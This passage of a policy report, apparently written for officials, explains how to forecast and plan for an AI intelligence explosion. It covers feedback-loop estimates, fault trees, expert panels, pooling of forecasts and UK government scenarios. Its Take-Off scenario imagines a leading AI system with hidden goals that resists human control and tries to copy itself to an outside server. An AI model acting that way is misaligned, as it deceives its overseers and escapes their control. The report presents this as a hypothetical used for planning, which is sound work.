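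This dispute matters for the invented ministry, whose cap applies to training runs above a set size. If experiments need ever more chips, a government that controls large data centres controls the pace of progress. If they do not, Forethought warns, rapid software progress would soon make measures based on computing power outdated for the leading developers. The ministry cannot compel companies to disclose their records, but it can ask research managers, as Cunningham and colleagues suggest, how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, and both.

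A shortage of data seems more likely to limit an intelligence explosion to certain fields than to prevent one. According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress beyond 2028. In mathematics and coding, companies increasingly make up for this by having a model attempt problems, checking its answers automatically and training it on the results. This method suits AI research because an AI agent can change a training procedure and quickly test whether it works better. It is less suited to biology, where finding out that an answer is wrong can take months of laboratory work.

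The tasks AI cannot do put a calculable limit on how much it can speed up a project. If people have to do a tenth of the work and AI does the rest instantly, the project finishes at most ten times sooner. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models two ways better technology affects this limit. Greater efficiency lets a company run more AI workers on the same chips without reducing the human part of the work, while greater capability shrinks that part. To get past the limit, an explosion would therefore need AI that keeps learning new kinds of research work. Chan and colleagues cite theoretical work by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues in which sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research overcomes the limit. However, nobody has good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate, or for how long.

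This friction could also mislead anyone watching for an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves one part of the process and then stalls. Suppose training a model involves two steps of equal cost, and AI makes one almost free. The total cost halves, which looks like a breakthrough, but the other step then accounts for nearly all the remaining cost. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as in making models run efficiently, and less in designing new kinds of model.

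### The length of each round

The standard growth model handles time worse than any other friction. Its equations treat improvement as continuous, but a company has to build one system before that system can help build the next. A leading training run can take three months or more. Ord calls the length of one such cycle the *generation time* and shows that it largely determines how an explosion would unfold.

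He illustrates this with a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose AI takes over the work of improving computer chips, and the first doubling of chip speed takes two years. The automated researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on. After four years the speed is infinite. This absurd result depends on each round taking half as long as the one before. If a round can never take less than some minimum time, only a finite number of rounds fit into four years, and the speed stays finite however much each round adds.

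Ord concludes that growth to infinity, which mathematicians call a singularity, is much less likely than the standard equations imply. This does not make an intelligence explosion equally unlikely, because growth can still be faster than exponential with a fixed generation time. Ord thinks it plausible that progress would speed up from a human pace to a much faster machine pace, stay there for a time, and then level off as AI approached some ceiling. The available chips, methods or training data might keep that ceiling well below the limits of intelligence itself.

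Generation time can also help check dramatic claims. If each generation takes three months, progress at ten times today's pace requires each new system to improve on the last by as much as AI now improves in two and a half years. Companies might avoid the wait by repeatedly improving a system they have already trained, or shorten it by making training more efficient, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much progress either approach can produce. Ord suggests that governments could require frontier companies to report their generation times, which would be easy to provide.

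The mathematics can also cause confusion about terms. Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" only for growth that reaches infinity in a finite time, which is a much stricter condition than years of progress happening in months. Showing that AI capabilities cannot become infinite therefore does not settle whether ten years of progress could happen in one.

### Whether the loop is strong enough yet

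Estimates of r apply to a world in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues derive a different test for the present, when AI does only part of it. They call an acceleration *self-sustaining* if AI progress keeps speeding up with no growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. Chan and colleagues regard self-sustaining acceleration as necessary for a software-driven explosion.

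The test multiplies three numbers, and the acceleration is self-sustaining if the result is above 1. The first is how much algorithms improve when research effort grows. Cunningham and colleagues put it at about 1, because they estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The second is how much capabilities improve when algorithms get better, which they put at 6.5 using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. The third is how much research effort increases when AI becomes more capable, for which they have almost no direct evidence. For the acceleration to sustain itself, this third number would have to exceed 1 divided by 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index would have to make AI research about 15% more productive.

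Anthropic's Claude models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. In a survey, Anthropic's engineers said AI had made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely an overestimate, but even a fourfold gain over 16 points is only about 9% a point, whereas 15% a point would have raised productivity more than ninefold. They conclude that the loop does not yet sustain itself, though it appears to be getting stronger.

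That conclusion is less secure than it looks. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but the estimates they review range from 1.5 to 10 times a year. If efficiency grew tenfold a year and nothing else in their formula changed, the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the observed 9%. At 2.5 times a year, it would rise to about 18%. The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and the newest models may add more per point than the older ones did. An official can fairly tell the minister that the best available calculation shows no self-sustaining acceleration up to mid-2026, but should not present the gap between 9% and 15% as a safety margin.

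### The philosophical case against

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad makes a broader case for doubting that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He argues that the growth assumptions behind this claim lack support. However, the median AI researcher surveyed in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gave roughly even odds that a related argument is broadly correct.

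Thorstad first argues that sustained accelerating growth is rare, so anyone who predicts it needs unusually strong evidence. He then argues that good ideas become harder to find, that a single slow component can hold back a whole process, and that physical limits eventually stop any growth. Finally, he points out that improvements in the inputs to intelligence often bring much smaller improvements in performance. In chess, Go and weather forecasting, for example, computing power has had to grow exponentially to produce roughly steady gains.

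His example of ideas getting harder to find is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Maintaining that pace took about 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Believers in an explosion can use the same example. An 18-fold increase is just over four doublings, while the number of transistors doubled about 20 times over the same period. If each of those doublings had also doubled the research workforce, as full automation might, the number of researchers would have grown much faster than the number needed. However, chip companies also spent far more on factories, and a software-driven explosion would have no comparable growth in equipment.

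Ord's work suggests an answer to Thorstad's point about performance. Chess ratings have risen roughly in a straight line, but the rating scale is logarithmic, so the odds of beating a fixed opponent have risen exponentially. Since there is no agreed unit of intelligence, the same progress can be described as steady or exponential. This weakens Thorstad's argument, but it equally weakens any claim that intelligence itself will explode. The ministry needs to know how much research AI can do and how quickly, which it can measure without defining intelligence.

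Thorstad also examines arguments from the philosophers David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom. Chalmers argued in 2010 that more intelligent systems would be at least proportionately better at designing intelligent systems, and observed that even the modest gap between Alan Turing and an average person makes a huge difference to what each can design. Thorstad replies that a comparison between people is little evidence that the same relationship would hold through many further steps, as the problems became harder. Bostrom argued that progress depends on effort divided by the problem's resistance, and that resistance might stay low. Thorstad finds Bostrom's reasons for expecting low resistance too weak to support the claim that rapid growth would last for a long time.

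Thorstad's objections weaken the strongest version of the hypothesis most. Physical limits mean that growth must end, but AI could still compress several years of progress into one before then. That would require r to stay above 1 for only a limited period, or even just the initial jump in the number of researchers. However, his point about the burden of proof still holds for the later claims in the chain, because evidence for a year or two of rapid software progress is not evidence that AI would become superintelligent.

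### Fault trees

A list of claims in a row suggests that disaster can happen in only one way. Engineers who study nuclear plants and aircraft allow for several by using a *fault tree*. They put the unwanted event at the top and work downwards, asking at each level what could cause the event above. They join causes with an AND gate if all of them must happen, and with an OR gate if any one would be enough. For example, a reactor might lose cooling if the main and backup pumps both fail, or if a pipe bursts.

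Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum applied the method to AI in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe for Risk and Decision Analysis* (2017). In the scenario they study, a system improves itself until it is superintelligent, people fail to contain it, and its goals are unsafe. They break these conditions down into more specific events and add possible interventions to show which events a given policy would make less likely. They offer the structure as a foundation for later estimates.

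Multiplying guessed probabilities through such a tree can turn small differences in judgment into a large difference in the result, and the final figure doesn't show how much they contributed. Suppose two officials at the ministry take automation for granted and estimate the other five claims in the chain. One gives each claim a probability of 0.6 and arrives at 8%, while the other gives each 0.9 and arrives at 59%. Both think every claim is more likely than not, and neither could easily prove the other wrong on any one of them, yet their results differ by a factor of more than seven.

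The result also depends on the number of steps. An official who split one claim into two and gave each half a probability of 0.6 would cut the result from 8% to under 5% without learning anything new. Someone who wants a low number can keep adding steps, so officials should compare the product with a direct estimate for the whole scenario and explain any large gap.

Multiplying the claims' probabilities is correct only if each probability assumes that all the earlier claims have come true. For example, companies might be unlikely to hand real power to the AI systems of 2026, but much more likely to hand it to a superintelligence if their competitors were doing so. Earlier claims coming true can also make a later one less likely, since a government that had watched an intelligence explosion begin might impose controls it would otherwise never have considered.

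Hidden common causes have an even larger effect. Suppose there is a 50% chance that intelligence is far more powerful than sceptics believe, in which case each of the five claims has a probability of 0.9. Otherwise each has a probability of 0.3. The average probability of each claim is still 0.6, and an official who multiplied these averages would conclude that all five claims have an 8% chance of being true together. The correct figure is roughly 30%, the average of 59% in the first case and about 0.2% in the second.

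Multiplying probabilities along one chain also leaves out other routes to the same harm. AI could become superintelligent after decades of steady progress, or attackers could use much weaker systems to cause a disaster. If the software loop is too weak to speed up progress by itself, better AI can still earn more revenue, which pays for more chips, which produce better AI. Cunningham and colleagues expect this revenue loop to be slower.

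Suppose the probability of catastrophe is 8% through an intelligence explosion, 10% through steady progress to superintelligence, and 5% through misuse of weaker systems, and the three routes are independent. The chance of catastrophe through at least one of them is about 21%. A policy that completely blocked the explosion route would lower this to about 14.5%, removing less than a third of the total risk. An adviser who looked only at the explosion route would wrongly report that the policy had removed all of it.

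Even if nobody trusts the numbers, the tree can show the ministry which routes to disaster each policy would affect. A cap on large training runs acts near the bottom of the tree, on acceleration, and does nothing about attackers using systems that already exist. Emergency plans act near the top, on whether an AI failure becomes a national disaster, so they would help on all three routes.

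## Questioning experts and using their disagreement

Some claims in the scenario have not yet been measured, so the ministry has to rely on judgment for those. *Expert elicitation* is a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities and reasons from experts. Phoning a few well-known researchers is quicker, but each will answer a slightly different question, and nobody can check the answers afterwards. A minister may find the recorded reasons more useful than the probabilities, because they show which claims experts disagree about, why they disagree, and whether those claims affect the choice of policy.

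### Running a panel

Suppose the ministry gives ten weeks of its six months to a panel of 20 experts (illustrative figures). The panel needs people who build frontier models, and academics who doubt that those models can do original research. The later claims in the chain concern power and harm, so the panel also needs economists, security specialists and people who have managed emergencies.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger panel, which the non-profit Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed monthly since June 2025. The first three surveys included 339 experts: 119 policy specialists, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. The institute also surveys about 60 "superforecasters", people who have been exceptionally accurate in forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the public.

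People who accept such an invitation differ from those who decline. Staff of top AI companies made up 18% of the experts invited but 8% of those who answered. People with ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that includes many who work on AI risk, made up 14% of those invited and 28% of those who answered. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for this, and their main results barely changed. A panel of 20 is too small to reweight, so the ministry has to balance its invitations and record who declined.

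Before questioning begins, each expert should declare interests such as employment, shares, grants and consultancies. They should also declare positions they have taken in public, since someone who has staked their reputation on a forecast may find it hard to abandon.

Officials then define each event precisely enough that an outsider could later judge whether it happened. "Will there be an intelligence explosion by 2030?" is too vague, because a believer and a sceptic could both claim to have been right about the same events. The ministry might ask instead whether, in some six-month period before 2030, AI will progress as much as it did from the start of 2021 to the start of 2024. It would also need to specify how to measure progress, who will judge, and what the judges should do if companies withhold the data.

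Small slips in wording can change what an answer means. Murphy and colleagues first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The survey had asked what share of the panel would, in 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description of AI progress. A respondent could answer 25% because they were certain that a quarter of the panel would choose it, or because they saw a one-in-four chance that everyone would. The institute corrected its wording after critics pointed this out.

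The experts next write down their estimates and reasons in private. Pooling judgments works best when they are independent, and a famous professor who speaks first can sway the others. For quantities, each expert on the institute's panel gives three figures: a middle estimate, one that the expert thinks has a 25% chance of being too high, and one with a 25% chance of being too low. This separates each expert's own uncertainty from disagreement between experts. Across the questions where the two could be separated, Murphy and colleagues found that each accounted for about half of the total variation. Much of the uncertainty would therefore have remained even if all the experts had given the same middle estimates.

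After giving their private estimates, the experts discuss them to test each other's reasons. The chair can ask each side to summarise the other's argument until the other side accepts the summary. The experts then revise their estimates in private and explain any change. Officials should keep the estimates from both rounds, since it matters whether the panel converged because of a new fact or because the sceptics got tired.

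Finally, the ministry scores the experts' forecasts. It cannot score a forecast for 2030 before the bill is due, so it adds questions that resolve within four months, such as whether a company will report a certain level of automation. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. An expert who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it does not. Experts get their best expected score by stating what they really believe. Nobody yet knows whether accuracy over months predicts accuracy over decades, but Murphy and colleagues plan to study this.

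None of this is expensive. The institute pays experts $2,000 for a year of monthly surveys, and the median expert spent 44 minutes on each. At that rate, surveying 20 experts would cost $40,000 a year, not including staff.

### Choosing a method

The procedure above borrows from four established methods, which suit different purposes.

| Method | How it works | What it does well | Main weakness |
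|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | Many experts answer the same questions once, separately | Shows the range of opinion in a field | Hurried answers, and no chance to challenge the reasons |
| Delphi rounds | A small panel answers anonymously, reads a summary of everyone's reasons and answers again | Brings out reasons without letting senior people dominate | Pressure to agree can hide a real split |
| Performance-weighted panel | Experts also answer test questions whose answers the organisers know, and better scores earn more weight | Reduces the influence of confident people who are often wrong | No test question closely resembles an intelligence explosion |
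| Forecasting tournament | People compete for accuracy on many questions, often for months | Identifies good forecasters | Slow, and can reward only forecasts that resolve |

A forecasting tournament would take too long for the ministry. In the one that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022, 169 forecasters spent four months on questions about catastrophic risks and went through four stages of deliberation (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). Weighting experts' answers by their performance would also be hard to defend here, because it could favour whoever is best at predicting next month's benchmark scores, while the minister needs to know about research bottlenecks and institutions. Delphi rounds with a few scored questions fit the timetable, and the ministry can take the wider range of opinion from published surveys.

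### What recent studies asked

Published forecasts seem to disagree about when advanced AI will arrive, partly because researchers ask about different events. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the research group AI Impacts surveyed people who had published at leading AI conferences. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of its panel in April and May 2026. METR (2025) ran a small pilot with the institute, questioning ten superforecasters and eight people with experience of AI research or forecasting, whom it calls experts. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025.

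| Study | Event | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 survey | AI can, unaided, accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 50% by 2047 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 survey | For any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers | 50% about 69 years later |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that a commercially available AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost | 80% before 2100; if it happens, the median year is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters |
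| METR, 2025 | In some two-year period before 2029, AI progresses as much as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024 | Experts 20%, superforecasters 8% |
| Field and colleagues, 2025 interviews | AI develops better AI, which does the same faster, until the process needs no human involvement | No probability; 20 of 25 called automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent AI risks |

The first two rows come from the same survey and describe nearly the same achievement, since an occupation is largely a collection of tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, reports the gap between them and a shift in the first date from 2060 to 2047 in a single year. Any such date depends partly on the analysts' judgment. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that each respondent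 gave only three pairs of years and probabilities, so analysts had to decide how to draw a full curve for each person and how to combine the curves.

The institute's date of 2050 assumes that the event happens before 2100, which the experts thought 80% likely. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore about 40%, not 50%, and the chance by 2039, the experts' 25% point, is about 20%. The institute's definition also requires a commercial product, so a company that automated its research and kept the system to itself could start an intelligence explosion years before the event occurred. Of the 20 people who gave Field and colleagues a clear view on this, half expected companies to keep such systems to themselves.

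METR's question is the closest to the minister's. It measures progress in *effective compute*, the computing power that older methods would have needed to match a newer model. If a model uses twice as much computing power, and better methods halve the amount needed for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. An imaginary panel of experts would judge when two models perform equally well. METR found signs that some participants still interpreted the question differently from others, and it describes the results as only suggestive.

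The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, updates its forecasting model every few months. One milestone it forecasts is an AI so good at programming that a leading company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using it. The forecast relies heavily on METR's *time horizon*, the length of programming task, measured in human working time, that AI can complete with a given reliability. In early 2026 one of the forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo, lowered his estimate of the time horizon needed for this milestone from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That brings the milestone closer even if the measured trend stays the same, so anyone comparing two updates should check whether the trend or the requirement changed.

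Field and colleagues report participants' reasons rather than probabilities. In sixteen of their interviews, participants raised technical doubts about explosive growth, though only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself. Fifteen participants distinguished carrying out research from choosing what to research, and often expected choosing to be harder for AI. The sample leans towards people who take the subject seriously, because some participants had written about it or attended workshops on self-improving models, and others were recruited through personal contacts. Only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to take part. The figure of "20 out of 25" therefore cannot be taken as the view of AI researchers in general, and Field and colleagues do not present it that way.

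### How earlier forecasts fared

Experts have repeatedly underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters put the chance of AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and domain experts put it at 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025, and the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) published the figures afterwards. The two forecasts have Brier scores of about 0.95 and 0.84, where lower is better, while a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. One event is weak evidence, since things with a 2% chance sometimes happen, but both groups also underestimated progress on three well-known benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

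The pattern continued in a survey of November and December 2025, in which the median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of the hard problems on a programming benchmark in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. However, the test set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved 5 and earlier models had together solved 3.

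In the survey of April and May 2026, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete 3.4-hour tasks with 80% reliability, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3.1 hours at the same reliability for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. Even the AI Futures Project, which expects rapid change, wrote in its early 2026 update that AI programming had advanced faster than it expected.

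Forecasts of human-level AI have a different record. Like Good, Hans Moravec, a pioneer of forecasting from the growth of computing power, set his date too early. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), he predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each predicted the late 2020s.

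Both kinds of error can occur at once, because scores on problems with checkable answers can rise quickly while AI systems still lack something that a whole job requires. Officials therefore have good reason to treat the median expert's next benchmark forecast as too low. But the benchmark record does not justify raising the probability of an intelligence explosion by the same proportion, because an explosion also depends on bottlenecks that benchmarks do not measure. Officials should also date every forecast they quote, since experts may change their minds within months.

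### What an average hides

Suppose half of the ministry's panel puts the probability of an intelligence explosion this decade at 1% and the other half puts it at 40%. The ordinary average is 20.5%. Some forecasters prefer to take the geometric mean of the odds, where odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. A probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99, or 0.0101, and 40% is odds of 2 to 3, or 0.667. Their geometric mean, the square root of their product, is 0.082, which converts back to a probability of 7.6%.

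People who put the risk at 1% think both figures are far too high, and people who put it at 40% think both are far too low. Yet a briefing that gave only one figure would appear to report a moderate consensus, and the ministry could nearly triple the apparent risk by changing the formula.

Each method also has a weakness. If the sceptics wrote 0.1% instead of 1%, the ordinary average would barely move, from 20.5% to about 20%, but the geometric mean would fall from 7.6% to 2.5%, even though few people can reliably tell a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk when the event has no precedent. The median, which many surveys use, is unaffected by how extreme the answers are, but one expert can change it sharply. With five experts at 1% and four at 40%, the median is 1%, but if a single sceptic moves from 1% to 40%, it becomes 40%.

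Pooling experts' answers works well when the experts have different information and their errors partly cancel out, but badly when they hold different theories, one of which is probably wrong. On some questions in the institute's first surveys, the answers are so far apart that almost none are close to the median. For example, a quarter of the experts predicted that drugs discovered with AI would earn most of the revenue from newly approved US medicines in 2040, while another quarter predicted less than 10%.

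The ministry's briefing should therefore give both camps' figures, the number of people in each and their main reasons. If it needs a pooled figure for a calculation, it should state the pooling formula and repeat the calculation with 1% and 40%. If the preferred policy is the same in every case, the minister can choose it without resolving the dispute.

### Finding the claim behind a disagreement

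If the policy depends on which experts are right, officials need to find the claim that divides them. They can ask each expert how likely the risk would seem if they learned that a particular claim was true. If two experts who started with very different probabilities give similar answers, their disagreement about that claim explains most of their disagreement about the risk.

In METR's pilot, the median expert put the chance of a threefold acceleration at 20% and the median superforecaster put it at 8%. When METR asked them to suppose that AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians became 20.5% and 18%, nearly closing the gap. This shift suggests that the superforecasters had mostly doubted that AI would become that capable by 2027. Neither group changed its forecast much when asked to suppose that AI beat people on a benchmark of day-long research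 tasks, because many already expected that.

The pilot also asked about extreme events, including disasters on the scale of COVID-19 and a halving or doubling of world energy use within a year. The experts' median probability was above 18% for every event, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained even when METR told both groups to assume a tenfold acceleration. The experts generally thought such an acceleration implied human-level AI, which would transform the physical world. Many superforecasters expected physical barriers and human intervention to prevent that transformation.

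With 18 participants, these medians could easily shift. But *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in economics, where experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy and less about how quickly AI would progress. If the ministry's panel divides in the same way, better data on the speed of AI research will not bring the experts' views closer. The ministry would do better to commission work on the later claims in the chain, such as how quickly an AI that is excellent at research could affect factories, power grids or hospitals.

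Participants in the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe disagreed about those claims too. Some found it obvious that an AI able to automate AI research would also succeed at most other things. Others thought the AI would need costly new data, or slow trial and error in the real world, for each new field. Who is right depends partly on *sample efficiency*, meaning how little data a system needs to learn a new task. If sample efficiency is low, large effects outside a company could lag behind automated research inside it, and a government could use that delay.

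The ministry can turn such disputes into questions for its panel.

| What divides the experts | A question that separates them |
|---|---|
| Whether a few tasks that AI cannot do will hold back the rest | If AI writes and runs every experiment but people still choose them, how much faster does a company progress? |
| Whether research keeps producing new work for people | Two years after AI can do all of today's research tasks, how much of the work will people still be doing? |
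| Whether gains build on one another | If AI doubles a company's research output with no extra chips, how long will the next doubling take? |
| Whether skill at AI research carries over | How long would a system that can automate AI research need to become expert at designing drugs? |

The panel can ask each expert beforehand what result would change their mind, and by how much, so that it is harder for either camp to explain away new evidence. Field and colleagues asked participants what milestones or evidence to look for, and 22 of the 25 interviews contain an answer. One participant, a doctoral student, suggested looking for an AI that proposes a new method for the later stages of training and proves that it works on a large model. An expert who can't name any such result may still be right, but the ministry will learn little from asking them again next year.

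### When the best-informed experts work for the companies

Company researchers see firsthand how often new models fail. They may also own shares whose value depends on the answer, and confidentiality agreements can stop them from explaining their reasoning. A company gains from predicting dramatic progress when it seeks investment, and from making the danger look remote when it faces a cap on training runs. Because the direction of the bias can change, the ministry cannot correct for it by discounting everything company staff say by a fixed amount.

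Academics also have incentives. A doctoral student told Field and colleagues that people who raise an intelligence explosion in academic circles risk being treated as cranks, while a professor said that academics who do not criticise an idea can seem uninformed. A company researcher thought that academics feared losing funding. Company staff cited their experience at work, where objections from two years earlier had turned out to be wrong. But people who are already convinced also tend to leave universities for AI companies, so company staff would be more confident than academics even if working there had changed nobody's mind.

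Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, which seems to contradict the divide that Field and colleagues describe. But only 20 of the 76 industry experts on the institute's panel worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The leaders of frontier companies predicted that human-level or superhuman AI would arrive between 2026 and 2029, while most of the panel expected much slower progress. Agreement among broad professional groups is therefore weak evidence of what the few hundred people closest to automated research think.

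If the ministry excluded those people, it would lose its best information. It can instead separate what they have observed from what they predict. A company researcher can say how often AI agents need human help, or how long staff wait for chips, and officials can ask a rival company or a former employee the same questions. Former employees can speak more freely, though they may still own shares or hold a grudge. Company staff can also give probabilities, but the ministry should then report the panel's result with and without their estimates. If leaving them out lowers the figure from 15% to 6% (again illustrative), the minister should see both numbers and the reasons for the gap.

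The people who run these studies have interests too. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also pays for work to reduce AI risk, helped fund the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. Field and colleagues received money from a training programme for AI safety researchers. They also used Claude, a product of one of the companies whose staff they interviewed, to sort participants' views for their charts. They disclose this, and it does not make their findings wrong. The ministry should apply the same standard to itself. Its division that promotes the AI industry has a stake in the answers, so it should not write the questions alone.

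## Building scenarios and rehearsing them

A panel can tell the ministry how likely experts think an intelligence explosion is and why they disagree, but not how well the AI bill would work if one began. Officials test that with a *scenario*, an internally consistent account of one possible future that is not meant as a prediction. The UK government has built two sets of AI scenarios and published its method, so outsiders can see where its officials relied on judgement.

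### How 32 futures became five

The *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* presents scenarios built in 2023 by the Government Office for Science, which advises UK ministers on science. The office began with five *critical uncertainties*, very important factors that nobody can predict with confidence: how capable AI becomes, who owns it and has access to it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how countries deal with one another. For each uncertainty, it described two plausible but extreme outcomes for 2030. Choosing one outcome for each gives 32 possible futures.

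For *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), the Government Office for Science compared every outcome with every other and removed the combinations that made no sense, which left 13 scenarios. Experts then voted for the five they judged most diverse and informative.

This method is less objective than the arithmetic makes it look. The team chose the uncertainties, and adding a sixth would have doubled the number of futures to 64. The experts voted for a varied set of scenarios, so a scenario's selection is not evidence that it is likely. The office consulted more than 70 experts, but it worked quickly to be ready for the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, and it warned that it might have missed some evidence or perspectives.

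### The 2026 set and its Take-Off scenario

The office published a new set of scenarios in June 2026. It now uses six uncertainties, because reviewers' comments led it to separate AI's effect on jobs from how widely people use AI. It scores each uncertainty from 1 to 5, with the ends of the scale marking the plausible range for 2030, so even a 1 for capability means AI substantially better than today's. The table gives the scores for the scenarios with the slowest and fastest progress.

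| Uncertainty | A score of 1 | A score of 5 | Slow Burn | Take-Off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI struggles with long, open-ended tasks | AI outperforms experts in nearly all cognitive abilities | 1 | 5 |
| Distribution and access | A few companies and countries monopolise the frontier | Many compete, and open models are about as good as closed ones | 3 | 2 |
| Security | AI often evades control, and misuse is severe | AI acts as intended, and misuse is less frequent and severe | 4 | 1 |
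| Adoption | Use is regular but uneven, and AI has little autonomy | AI runs through the whole economy with significant autonomy | 1 | 4 |
| Labour displacement | AI mostly helps workers | AI replaces large numbers of workers | 1 | 5 |
| Global cooperation | Rivalry leads to fragmentation and conflict | Rivalry persists, but countries agree on shared standards | 3 | 1 |

Take-Off describes an intelligence explosion and what follows. Automated AI research sets off rapid self-improvement, and from 2029 the leading systems outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A partnership between the US government and the leading American companies controls the best systems. China has nationalised its AI sector and is close behind, so both sides neglect safety. The leading system has picked up hidden goals in training and resists human control. A leaked memo suggests it tried to copy itself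 to an outside server, but each incident looks isolated and each fix appears to work. Officials still approve major decisions, mostly by accepting AI recommendations they struggle to understand.

The other three scenarios lie between these extremes. In Open Frontier, progress slows, but powerful open models spread, along with their misuse. In Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, AI comes to match most people at most cognitive tasks. Augmented Growth brings an economic boom with people still in charge of most work, while Transformation Economy brings mass unemployment. The office added Augmented Growth to better balance risks and opportunities, and merged two older scenarios into Take-Off to make room for it. It also cut Take-Off's security score to 1. The closest 2023 scenario had scored 4, which was odd because it described AI escaping control.

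These scores are judgements, and the office does not always apply them consistently. For example, it gives Slow Burn a 3 for distribution in the scenario itself but a 2 in its list of changes.

A bigger problem for anyone studying an intelligence explosion is that Take-Off, the only scenario with very fast progress, also has the lowest scores for security and cooperation. If the ministry's standby power fails in Take-Off, officials cannot tell whether it failed because AI advanced too fast for the law, deceived the auditors or was controlled by a foreign government. They would need at least one more version, in which progress is just as fast but people keep control of the systems.

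### Leaving out the government's own response

All five scenarios assume that the UK government does nothing new about AI. The office did this so that departments could test policies against the scenarios. If a scenario already contained a licensing law, nobody could use it to find out what a licensing law would add.

The drawback is that the scenarios become less believable as they get worse. In Take-Off, unemployment rises above recession levels and crowds protest against AI, yet British ministers do nothing while the US and Chinese governments take over their countries' AI industries. A real government would act, though perhaps unwisely. The office itself notes that public distrust could provoke significant intervention, but it leaves such intervention out of scope.

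This matters more for countries that can influence the leading AI systems. Britain in Take-Off has little influence over them, so its inaction mainly affects the harm at home. The invented ministry's country has two frontier companies, so a cap there might slow the acceleration itself. Its officials should therefore run each scenario twice, once to test the policy against events as written and once to ask how the policy would have changed those events, including how companies and rival governments would have reacted.

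### Should scenarios carry probabilities?

The office gives no likelihoods. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank with its own AI scenarios, considered adding them but decided against it because it wanted policymakers to take each future seriously and study the decisions that lead to it. A busy department will probably skip a scenario labelled 5% likely, and may plan only for one labelled 60%.

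The office also says that its five scenarios overlap and that the real future could move from one to another, so giving them probabilities that add up to 100% would make no sense. And a full scenario contains so many details that the chance of all of them coming true is close to zero.

However, readers who receive no probabilities tend to supply their own. Some will treat five scenarios as equally likely, which gives an intelligence explosion a 20% chance only because the office wrote five scenarios. Climate researchers argued about this after the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published emissions scenarios without probabilities in 2000. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected that users would guess the odds themselves, with less knowledge than the experts. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied that emissions depend on human choices,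 which do not have probabilities in the way that natural processes do.

Scenario writers who refuse to give probabilities tend to reveal them anyway. The Government Office for Science expects frontier AI to stay highly concentrated until 2030, which implies that it doubts its own Open Frontier scenario, in which many companies and countries compete. Readers would learn more if scenario writers stated their probabilities and explained them.

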